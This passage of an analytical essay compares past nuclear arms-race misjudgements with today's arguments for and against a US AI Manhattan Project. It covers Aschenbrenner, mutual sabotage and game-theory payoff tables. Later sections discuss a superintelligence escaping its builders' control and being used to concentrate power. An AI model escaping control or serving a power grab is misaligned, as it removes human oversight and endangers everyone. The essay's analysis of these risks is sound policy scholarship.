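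The Soviet bomb project benefited from more than spying. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) also lists the information that the Americans published after the war, the German scientists who went to work in the Soviet Union, and the "incalculable advantage" of knowing for certain that a bomb could work. Doubt on that point had held the Americans back until 1941. Once the United States had used the bomb, secrecy at Los Alamos could not have kept Stalin from knowing that it worked.

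### The Soviet bomb arrives early

American analysts knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build a bomb, but they were wrong about when it would succeed. According to the CIA historian Steury, in October 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

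The analysts' main mistake was about uranium. Pre-war geological surveys showed little high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and the Americans and British had bought up most of the supply elsewhere. But there was good evidence that the Soviets were making uranium metal. From January 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity is useful for extracting uranium metal, and nobody could think of a non-nuclear use for so much of it. The analysts worked out that the Soviets seemed to be building two large plutonium reactors, but concluded that they could not have enough ore to run them. In fact the Soviets had been mining usable deposits in the Urals since 1946.

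Groves could find no German factories, but he still feared Germany because he thought they might be hidden. Three years later, the analysts found signs of a Soviet industry and explained them away. They also based their timetable on the American project, as Compton had when he predicted German bombs for 1943. Assuming that a rival would progress as the United States had led to overestimating Germany and then underestimating the Soviet Union.

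Even after American aircraft had collected radioactive traces of the Soviet test, the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, preferred for a while to believe there had been a laboratory accident, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. The CIA's director told Congress that his agency's forecast had been off by only a "few months", the National Security Archive reports. That is roughly fair for the earliest date the agency had given for a Soviet bomb, but the date it considered most probable was almost four years too late.

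### Why nobody could trade the monopoly away

Bohr proposed international control of the bomb in 1944, before it was built, but Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists five more American proposals over the next two years. The last was the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He proposed an international authority to control and inspect atomic work everywhere, and no country would be able to veto its enforcement. The United States would give up its bombs in stages as each part of the system began to work. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that a ban on the bomb come first.

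The order mattered because whichever side moved first would be vulnerable. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own project while the Americans still had bombs and only promised to disarm later. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to give up the bombs that offset the Soviet army in Europe, just as American troops were going home, with no way to check whether Stalin was secretly building his own. Gosling writes that "neither side budged an inch".

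On 30 December the commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (New York Herald Tribune, reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*). The Soviet Union then opposed it in the Security Council. After a second Soviet refusal the following year, the majority decided that further talks were useless (Shils, *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*, written at the time).

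It is doubtful that either the United States or the Soviet Union wanted an agreement on atomic energy enough for their rivalry to be a trust dilemma, in which both sides would prefer that nobody raced but neither dares to stop first. Documents from Stalin's archive show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the Baruch Plan talks closely, but the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* says they did not necessarily think an agreement possible, or even desirable. In Washington, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), a growing number of prominent officials thought the United States could and should keep its monopoly. According to OSTI, the American side never considered concessions on the main structure of the plan.

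The American monopoly probably made an agreement to control the bomb harder to reach. An agreement would have kept the Soviet Union in second place, at least for a time, when it was only a few years from catching up. By April 1950, after the Soviet test, the Americans were demanding more too. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's secret review of policy towards the Soviet Union, argued that a ban on atomic weapons alone would disarm the United States more than its rival, so any deal would also have to cover conventional forces.

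### Calls to use the monopoly before it ended

If a hostile power's bomb is intolerable, a country that builds the bomb first must still stop the other side from building one. Some people drew that conclusion while the United States still had the only bombs.

The most surprising of them was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. In a private letter of September 1945 he said that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but that he would not dream of advocating it. From that autumn, though, he advocated threatening war. He wanted the countries that favoured international control to form an alliance and tell the Soviet Union to join it or fight. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, argues that critics have blurred an important distinction, because someone who threatens war expecting the other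 side to give in does not think he is choosing war. Until 1947 Russell usually said that the Russians would probably give in.

By the spring of 1948 Russell had stopped believing this. "I do not think the Russians will yield without war," he wrote in a private letter to an American correspondent (*BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*; Russell 1948). He expected the Red Army to overrun Western Europe up to the Straits of Dover, and he thought most of the region's educated people would die in labour camps. He also thought atomic bombs would at first have to be dropped on Western Europe, because Russia was out of range. "Even at such a price," he wrote, "I think war would be worth while." Perkins knows of no other occasion, in public or private, when Russell recommended the threat while expecting it to fail.

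In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, Blitz defends Russell on the ground that he meant the threat of war to prevent a worse one later. Russell reasoned that appeasement would fail with Stalin because it had failed with Hitler. Einstein shared Russell's hope for a world government, but he would have invited the Russians to join and, if they refused, started without them and let them join later.

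Russell's letter also shows how much such plans depended on intelligence. Strategists had told him that the West could safely wait, because in a few years it would be stronger and Russia would still have no atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb sixteen months after the letter.

Von Neumann, who had worked on the Nagasaki bomb, wanted to attack without delay. American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a short review of a book about him, quotes his remark, printed in Life magazine: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

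The idea also had supporters inside the government. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent the White House a report in favour of striking an enemy before it could attack with atomic weapons. They agreed that the president should consider it, but told him that the decision was political. In 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for being ready to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". When General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview that year, the air force chief of staff removed him from his post.

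Preventive war never became policy, and Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing "except peace". Gentile gives two reasons why the United States did not adopt it: Americans did not think their country should strike first, and nobody could say what would justify an attack, including whether it was enough that a communist government had predicted the end of capitalism or built a bomb.

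There was also a military reason. In 1949 the Joint Chiefs received the Harmon Report, a study of what atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would achieve. It estimated that the attacks would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might unite the population and strengthen its will to fight. An ultimatum backed by this attack would have been weak, because the attack would not have won the war. *NSC 68* accepted that the United States was unwilling to force agreements on Moscow by threatening it with atomic bombs. So the monopoly that scientists in 1940 had feared Hitler would gain gave the United States much less than a decisive advantage. Hitler might have used it with fewer scruples, but he too would have needed a large number of bombs to conquer a continent.

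The American monopoly on the bomb did not prevent the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the Soviet blockade of West Berlin that began that June. The Red Army did stay out of Western Europe, and the bomb may have been one reason. But CIA analysts at the time thought the Soviets were unlikely to attack the West, whatever threatening moves they made, and Steury says later research has vindicated them. Nobody can tell whether Stalin would have attacked if the United States had not had the bomb.

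### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test set off a new version of the argument, this time about a hydrogen bomb, which physicists had been considering for several years and called the Super. A fission bomb would heat heavy hydrogen until its nuclei fused. Because the fuel was cheap, the only limit on the size of the explosion was the difficulty of carrying the bomb. The members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, wrote in a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* that one such bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more. They asked a committee of scientists under Oppenheimer whether to start a crash programme.

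On 30 October 1949 the General Advisory Committee (1949) advised against a high-priority effort to build the Super, or hydrogen bomb, and none of the members present supported one. They gave it a better than even chance of success within five years, and they recommended producing more uranium and plutonium and developing smaller atomic weapons for the battlefield, so they were not objecting because they thought the Super impossible or because they opposed nuclear arms in general. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the Super, which "might become a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Rabi wanted the country to invite other nations to join a pledge, which they thought could work even without inspectors because instruments could probably detect a test, as they had detected a Soviet one the month before.

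To the claim that the Russians might build a Super anyway, the majority replied that an American one would not deter them from developing it, and that if they used theirs, the large American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. This directly challenged the race argument. When Frisch and Peierls called for a counter-threat in 1940, Britain had no means of retaliating against a German bomb. By 1949 the United States could already retaliate, so it did not need to match each new weapon to deter its use. Conant, who in 1941 had wanted America to make the atomic bomb before anyone else, signed the majority's advice against developing the Super.

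The weakness in the committee's reply was that it depended on American bombs surviving a first attack. *NSC 68* warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union could launch a devastating surprise attack. A few Supers might destroy the airfields from which the United States planned to retaliate. But the remedy is to protect the bombers or spread them out, and building its own Super would do neither.

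On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the Super would go ahead. According to a later account by Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could do it, and when they said yes, he replied that there was no choice. That reply did not address whether an American Super would make a Soviet one any less dangerous, which was the question the committee had tried to answer.

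Unlike Germany, the Soviet Union really was racing the United States, this time for the hydrogen bomb. Both countries had already studied the weapon when they began high-priority programmes at about the turn of 1950. The United States tested one in November 1952. The Soviet Union exploded a smaller bomb that used some fusion in August 1953 and a full-scale one in November 1955. The committee had been too hopeful in thinking it "by no means certain" that the Russians would have one within a decade. Even so, the physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that its advice had been basically correct (York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*). If the committee was right about retaliation, the real Soviet programme gave the United States no more reason to build the weapon than a mistaken fear of one would have.

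Most of the scientists who had opposed the Super went on working for the programme. *Are you really in a race?* reports that Daniel Ellsberg, the defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, believed only one person left it on principle. That person was his father, a factory designer who, like Rotblat, kept quiet about his reasons.

### The missile gap

Ellsberg had taken part in a mistaken race himself. In 1958 he joined the RAND Corporation, which did research for the air force, and worked seventy-hour weeks on how to prevent a Soviet surprise attack. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. In November a panel of experts gave President Eisenhower the secret Gaither Report, which warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead. The air force and the CIA expected them to have several hundred missiles, perhaps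 as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1960 or 1961. That many missiles might destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg and a young colleague did not join RAND's generous pension scheme, because neither expected to live long enough to draw on it.

In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles at four, all at one site. The United States had about forty. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and Ellsberg concluded that he had been bluffing.

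The small number of Soviet missiles was evidence of Soviet intentions as well as capabilities. Ellsberg realised that the Soviets could have built many more missiles in the three years since their first test and had chosen not to. That was the only period in which they could have gained the power to disarm the United States in a single strike, so the assumption that they were bent on world conquest, like Hitler, now looked doubtful.

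The army and navy had doubted the missile gap and argued for lower figures, but Belfield writes that officials sidelined them, and the new estimate was classified above Top Secret. The build-up continued, as the Manhattan Project had after Strasbourg. In October a defence official, Roswell Gilpatric, let the Soviets know in a speech that the United States had seen through their bluff. Nine days later they exploded the largest bomb ever tested. Belfield suggests that the speech humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later, which is possible but hard to establish.

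### Do countries usually overestimate their rivals?

Belfield adds two more cases to the missile gap and the German bomb. In the mid-1950s the United States estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range bombers, and built up a fleet of more than 2,500 itself. In the 1970s Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans were secretly breaking the treaty against biological weapons, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Partly because of this assumption, the Soviet Union broke the treaty itself, with the largest biological weapons programme in history.

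| What people believed | What was true | The error |
|---|---|---|
| Germany might use atomic bombs in 1943 | Germany had no bomb programme | Too high |
| The first Soviet atomic bomb would probably come in mid-1953 | It came in August 1949 | Too low |
| The Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range bombers | It had about 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and only ever made 93 | Too high |
| The Soviet Union would have several hundred missiles by 1960–61 | It had four in 1961 | Too high |
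| The United States was secretly keeping its biological weapons | Nixon had ended the programme | Too high |

One reader, Stefan Schubert, objected that the underestimates had no effect on Belfield's conclusions. He thought it hard to draw general lessons from selected cases and wanted a list of all the relevant ones, to see what usually happens.

He was right. Suppose that governments have feared a rival's crash programme twenty times and that the fear was justified in fifteen. A writer could truthfully tell the stories of the other five, but he could tell the same five if there had been five hundred justified fears, so the stories don't show how often such fears are mistaken. Mistaken races also make better stories, so they are more likely to be remembered. Belfield would like someone to find out whether governments more often overestimate or underestimate their rivals, perhaps starting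 with the United States during and after the Second World War. He suspects that overestimates are more common, since officials are cautious and arms makers profit from alarm.

A count would also have to separate whether a rival is building a weapon from how soon it will finish. In 1942 the Americans were wrong to think Germany was building a bomb. In 1949 they were right that the Soviet Union was building one but wrong about when it would finish. The Soviet bomb therefore shows that a real rival can be faster than expected, which matters to anyone who plans to wait and see, but it doesn't show whether fears of a race are usually justified. The biological weapons case is harder to classify because it involved both a false alarm and a missed threat. The Soviets believed in an American programme that did not exist, while Western governments failed to see the scale of the Soviet one until defectors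 described it around 1990.

Until somebody does the counting, the cases support only a modest conclusion. Governments have made large errors in both directions, even with expert advice, so a government's strong belief that it is in a race is poor evidence that it is in one.

### Would a later bomb have been better?

Without the fear of Germany, the bomb would probably have come several years later. Belfield thinks the delay might have been a decade. In its peak year the project cost about 0.4 per cent of American national income, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime for a weapon that nobody had proved possible. The Soviet Union would have had no American secrets to steal and no evidence from Hiroshima that the effort was worthwhile.

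But fear of the Soviet Union would have given the United States a new reason to build the bomb. Suppose it had decided to do so during the Berlin blockade, with the preliminary research already done. The wartime project took 31 months from Roosevelt's approval of the plants to the Trinity test. At that pace, a project begun in June 1948 would have finished in January 1951, and at half that pace, in August 1953. On these assumptions, the delay would have been five and a half to eight years, somewhat less than Belfield's decade.

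Belfield prefers a later bomb mainly because an agreement on control might have been easier after Stalin died in March 1953. At half the wartime pace, the first bomb would have arrived five months after his death. The argument is appealing, but it addresses only one of the two governments that let the Baruch Plan fail. American officials with a new monopoly in 1953 might have been as reluctant to give it up as those of 1946. A later bomb would also have spared Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the war with Japan might have lasted longer, and historians disagree about how much longer.

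Delaying the bomb would also have carried risks. In 1945 only one country was close to building one, but by the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain might all have been trying, each unsure how far the others had got, and Stalin could have succeeded first. The world would also have learned later what atomic weapons do to a city, perhaps in a war between two countries that both had them.

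These possibilities do not simply cancel out, and nobody can reliably estimate their probabilities. The delay is the best-supported part of Belfield's case, and it would have been valuable if governments had used the time well. Stopping at the end of 1944 would have gained them much less time, because the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford were already built and the scientists knew nearly everything they needed, so a later president could have restarted the work in months.

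## How is the Manhattan Project used in arguments about superintelligence?

People who want the United States to race to superintelligence cite the Manhattan Project as proof that a government can build a dangerous technology quickly once it takes the work seriously. Their opponents reply that the scientists who started the project overestimated Germany's progress toward a bomb. Both points are true, but whether racing would be wise today depends mostly on whether the winner would be safer than if nobody had raced.

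### The case for a new Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world is at stake in the race with China. In *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have an AGI project of some kind by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

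He has reasons besides fear of China for putting the government in charge. He thinks a private company cannot stop Chinese spies from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, which would give them the whole system. He also thinks superintelligence might let a company's chief executive overthrow the government, so he would rather rely on the laws, courts and chain of command that already govern nuclear weapons. And he expects competing companies to neglect safety because any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. A single project with a clear lead could use part of that lead to make its systems safe, then use its position to stop other countries from building dangerous ones.

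In 1940, Frisch and Peierls wanted Britain to have a bomb so that it could threaten to retaliate, which would not have stopped Germany from building one. Aschenbrenner wants more than that, a lead large enough to control who else gets superintelligence. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that people who favour racing tend to avoid the term "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies. But a country that could stop every rival from building superintelligence would have something close to a decisive strategic advantage.

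Aschenbrenner expects Washington to respond to AGI as it did to the atomic bomb. In his account, officials did little until most scientists came to believe a bomb was possible, and then the government acted. The history supports him on how governments react. But the scientists who persuaded Roosevelt were right about the bomb and wrong about Germany, so a growing consensus that superintelligence is possible would not show that China is building it.

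Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a forecast, though he also calls the project the only sane option. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compares the forecasts with later events and finds the ones about computing and energy more convincing than the ones about politics. For instance, Aschenbrenner expected the government to tighten security, but it has loosened controls on chip exports.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI the first of its 32 recommendations to Congress, according to MeriTalk. The commission described AGI as a system that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", and it wanted the Pentagon to give the work national priority. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's view that the two countries were "neck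 and neck", with the leader varying from one technology to another. That view concerns technology in general and does not show that China had a crash programme for AGI. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners the following February, reported a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China.

President Trump's Genesis Mission uses the comparison for a different purpose. In his executive order of 24 November 2025, Trump said America was in a race for dominance in AI and called for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. He asked the Department of Energy, which inherited the project's laboratories, to build a computing platform for scientific research. The department is to use the government's scientific data to train models and AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate research. Trump gave it 60 days to list at least 20 scientific and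 technological challenges for the platform, and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one. He did not ask for AGI or for the companies to merge, so the order does not create the project that Aschenbrenner and the commission had in mind.

### Why a race might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions of the argument for racing, that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and act to protect their own survival. They argue that if both are true, racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile, because to win, a state would have to avoid war, losing control of the AI and a concentration of power at home.

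A superintelligence that could neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons would threaten the rival's survival, so the rival would have reason to attack the data centres or chip factories before the project finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the project might avoid an attack and find a problem with each. The rival might not understand what is coming, but then it is not racing, and there is no reason to race it. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or the rival might hold back because it expects to win, but then the race must be close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety. Spying creates a similar problem, because the lead disappears if the rival can steal the work, and the rival has more reason to attack if it cannot.

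The early Cold War gives some reason to doubt that a rival would attack. The United States expected to lose its monopoly on the bomb and still decided against preventive war. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. But they think a state might take the risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They also expect a race to increase the risk of war in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

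Loss of control follows from the same assumptions. A system that could defeat any great power's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman also argue that only very fast progress would give one state a decisive advantage, since rivals could match or disrupt slow progress. Fast progress leaves little time to work out how to control the system, and a race tempts each side to move people and money away from that work.

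The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Aschenbrenner cites this danger as a reason not to leave superintelligence to private companies. But the checks he trusts include generals who refuse illegal orders, and a government with an obedient superintelligence might not need the generals. Katzke and Futerman think the system would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Nobody knows how to design such a system, and a hurried, secret project would be poorly suited to working it out.

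Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, but their conclusion depends on it. Someone who accepts both their assumptions but thinks a careful project has only a one per cent chance of losing control could still want to race without contradiction. Their argument is most damaging to Aschenbrenner's position, because he expects very fast progress and severe safety problems.

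He would answer that a lead gives time to solve those problems. Rendall and colleagues reply that the lead helps only if the United States reaches superintelligence without China overtaking or attacking it, then intimidates or disarms China without unacceptable losses, and has a government that wants to use the lead for safety. They especially doubt the last condition, because the Trump administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would pursue the goals people meant to give it.

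The Manhattan Project gives more reason to doubt that a project ahead of its rivals will use the extra time to be careful, since someone with authority has to want to use it. By the end of 1944 the Americans were years ahead of Germany, and the men in charge had good evidence of it, but nobody slowed the work down to think about the bomb's consequences.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang oppose an AI Manhattan Project because they think other powers would respond if one country tried to seize a monopoly. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, for example by cyberattack, so each state can threaten to disable any rival project that looks destabilising. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it could discourage both a bid for monopoly and a war. They also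 fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote.

A balance based on mutual sabotage may not be stable. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that each project's security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival states to spy on and sabotage it. They rate the risk of war as high under both mutual sabotage and an American national project. They rate the risk of losing control as high for the national project but medium for mutual sabotage, which would at least slow everyone down. These ratings are their own judgements, and they work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to be able to halt AI development and eventually to halt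 it. The raids on the Norwegian heavy-water plant are a poor guide to whether sabotage would start a war, because Britain and Germany were already fighting one.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two states does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Critics of a moratorium usually assume that the race to superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma, while Katzke and Futerman argue that it is a trust dilemma.

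In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues built a model that can produce either. A state that pauses puts safety first, so it goes more slowly but never loses control of its own system. A state that races goes faster, but if it wins, its system has a 15 per cent chance of escaping control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1. If either state loses control of its system, both states lose C. The winner's advantage, W, sets how badly the loser does, and at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence is measured by σ, and when σ is small, the state that is ahead almost always wins.

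The two tables below apply their formulas to equally capable states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. They show one state's pay-off, multiplied by 100 and rounded. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so its pay-off is 50. A state that races while the other pauses wins 82 per cent of the time, so its pay-off is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C), which the tables show as 57 when C is 1 and 20 when C is 4.

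Prisoner's dilemma (C = 1, so losing control is as bad as a safe win is good):

| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 50 | 6 |
| Race | 57 | 28 |

Trust dilemma (C = 4, so losing control is four times as bad as a safe win is good):

| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 50 | −31 |
| Race | 20 | −18 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the trust dilemma, it does better by racing only if its rival races. With these settings, the first game becomes the second when C, which measures how bad losing control would be, reaches about 1.6. Above about 8.9, losing control is so bad that a state should pause even if its rival is racing, because racing too would only add to the danger.

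The other assumptions move these boundaries. Each row of the next table changes one of them and leaves the rest as they were.

| Assumption | Both pausing is stable if C is above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| As in the tables above | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Losing the race is less bad (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty about how to build superintelligence (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
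| Racing carries a 5 per cent risk, not 15 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| One state would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice | 3.6 | 16.4 |

So the two camps can agree on the logic but disagree about which game describes the race. Someone will see a prisoner's dilemma over a wider range of costs if they think that the loser of the race loses everything, that the way to superintelligence is clear, and that a racing project would be fairly safe.

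The last row is a reason not to rely on a large lead. A lead makes the leader more willing to pause but the state behind less willing, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. With the lead in that row, if C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and its rival races anyway. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion.

A trust dilemma does not guarantee restraint, since both sides racing is also a stable outcome. Each state's choice depends on how confident it is that the other will pause. When C is 2, with the other settings as in the first two tables, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79 per cent likely to do so. This threshold falls to 31 per cent when C is 4 and to 3 per cent when C is 8. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that an agreement could work even with far from perfect inspections, as long as both governments think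 losing control would be a disaster.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example of how a state can end up racing despite the danger. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not build, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. The United States will then build. An agreement that brought the chance of China building below 10 per cent would reverse the decision. They mention Compton's remark that Nazi slavery would be better than ending mankind, but their argument requires only that governments care about their own survival and believe that a race threatens it.

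The model includes only two states, which each choose once, and it ends when one of them succeeds. It also leaves out the possibility of war, which would make racing less attractive. Roussel and colleagues expect that more competitors would make pausing harder. Two members of the team belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but readers can check the algebra themselves.

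The weaker part of their paper is the claim that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. Much of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, including open letters, opinion polls, an AI safety summit in Britain and an executive order by President Biden. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Roussel and colleagues say competition still dominates, so their model shows that a moratorium could be in a state's interest, but not that any government sees it that way.

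### How like the bomb is superintelligence?

The race argument has the same steps for the atomic bomb and for superintelligence, but differences between the technologies and the rivals make some steps stronger and others weaker.

| | The bomb in 1942 | Superintelligence | Whom the difference helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Physics that scientists could calculate | No agreed method | Mostly opponents of racing |
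| Product | Does nothing until someone uses it | Acts by itself | Opponents of racing |
| Builder | One state project | Competing companies | Supporters of a government project |
| Openness | Secret | Related products on public sale | Mostly opponents of racing |
| Rival | At war and short of resources | At peace, with a large economy | Each side in part |

By 1942 physicists could calculate roughly how large an effort a bomb would take in any country, and whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody can make comparable calculations for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles. In the model, greater uncertainty about the method makes pausing more attractive, because neither side can be sure a sprint would succeed. But supporters of racing can answer that if nobody knows which method will work, a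 rival might find one that takes few resources, which was Oppenheimer's worry about Germany.

Rotblat's deterrent made sense because the Allies would control it. If a superintelligence escapes its builders' control, getting it first does not protect them, and the fourth step of the race argument fails. This difference matters most, and it clearly favours the opponents. Supporters can still reply that a careless rival's system would endanger everyone, so people who trust their own safety methods may want to finish first. Aschenbrenner also expects superintelligence to help defend against cyberattacks and new biological weapons, whereas a bomb could protect a country only by threatening retaliation. But both points assume that the builders' own system will stay under control.

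Roosevelt could have kept the United States out of the race by refusing to pay for a bomb. A president cannot stop AI development that way, because several companies already fund it themselves, and each can cite the others as a reason to race. Aschenbrenner has a strong argument here, since a single government project would remove that pressure among American companies. Barnett and Scher also count central control of safeguards among the advantages of a national project, although they consider the project unacceptably dangerous overall. But a single public project could go more slowly than the companies do now, so someone can accept Aschenbrenner's reasons for government control and reject his reasons for racing.

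Secrecy kept Germany from fearing an American bomb, but an AI project that needed trillions of dollars from Congress would be public from the start. Rendall and colleagues warn that even talk of a race may push China into one. But very large data centres are also hard to hide, and Katzke and Futerman think this would make it possible to check that nobody is building superintelligence, even though policing ordinary AI would be hopeless. They concede that this could change if developers learn to train such systems on scattered or much smaller sets of computers.

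AI's commercial uses also weaken the comparison with uranium. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* suggests that AGI may be "intelligence on tap", an input to thousands of products that companies combine with their own tools and infrastructure. In that case, a government could protect AGI's military uses without taking over the industry, as it does with most military technologies. It would also be unclear which hard step the government could stop China from reproducing. Both points would undermine the case for Aschenbrenner's project, since it would be less necessary and less able to control who else gets the technology.

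Finally, the United States was at war with Germany. The Allies had no prospect of an agreement with Hitler, and they knew the race would end when their armies reached Berlin. Peace with China supports the opponents of racing, because it makes an agreement possible and because a race could cause a war that would not otherwise happen. But China also has time and industry that Germany lacked, and the United States cannot search its laboratories as the Alsos mission searched Germany's. In these respects China is more like the Soviet Union after 1945, which really was building a bomb, than like Germany in 1942.

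### Rotblat as a model for AI researchers

Belfield wrote *Are you really in a race?* in 2022 with AI researchers in mind. He worried that well-meaning people would one day support a sprint to AGI because they thought an unsafe rival had some real chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of getting there first. At the Manhattan Project's peak share of national income, such a sprint would have cost about $84 billion a year at the time. He also found the mood at RAND in the 1950s uncomfortably familiar, because he had heard people who worked on AI risk talk about skipping pensions and being willing to work for nothing, as Ellsberg and his colleagues there had.

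When a reader asked what it would mean for scientists not to give up their power, Belfield answered that they do not have to join the advocates of a sprint in the hope of shaping it, and do not have to stay if it turns out there is no race and they have no influence over the project.

Since Belfield wrote this, several researchers have left AI companies and publicly explained why, which Rotblat could not do. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, announced in January 2025 that he had left the previous November. He called the race to AGI a very risky gamble and wrote that no company had solved the problem of making such systems pursue human aims. He argued that even a company that wanted to act responsibly would face rivals that cut corners to catch up, and that this would push everyone to go faster.

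In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with an open letter. He wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI and biological weapons, and that he had seen how hard it was, for himself and within the organisation, to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same month because the company had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT.

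None of the three left for Rotblat's reason, which was that a rival turned out not to be racing. Nobody doubts that the competitors in the race Adler objected to are real, so his reasoning is closer to that of the Chicago scientists who feared an arms race in 1945. Sharma's reasons were broader, and Hitzig's concerned a business decision.

The nearest equivalent to Rotblat would be someone who joined an AI company for fear that a less careful rival would build superintelligence first, and who then learned that the rival was far behind or not trying. Whether that person would leave depends partly on whether they had decided beforehand what evidence would change their mind, and partly on whether they could get that evidence. Rotblat had in effect decided beforehand, because he wanted the bomb only as a deterrent to a German one. Researchers can judge rival companies partly by the products they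 sell, but few could find out what a foreign government is planning, as Rotblat did through Chadwick.

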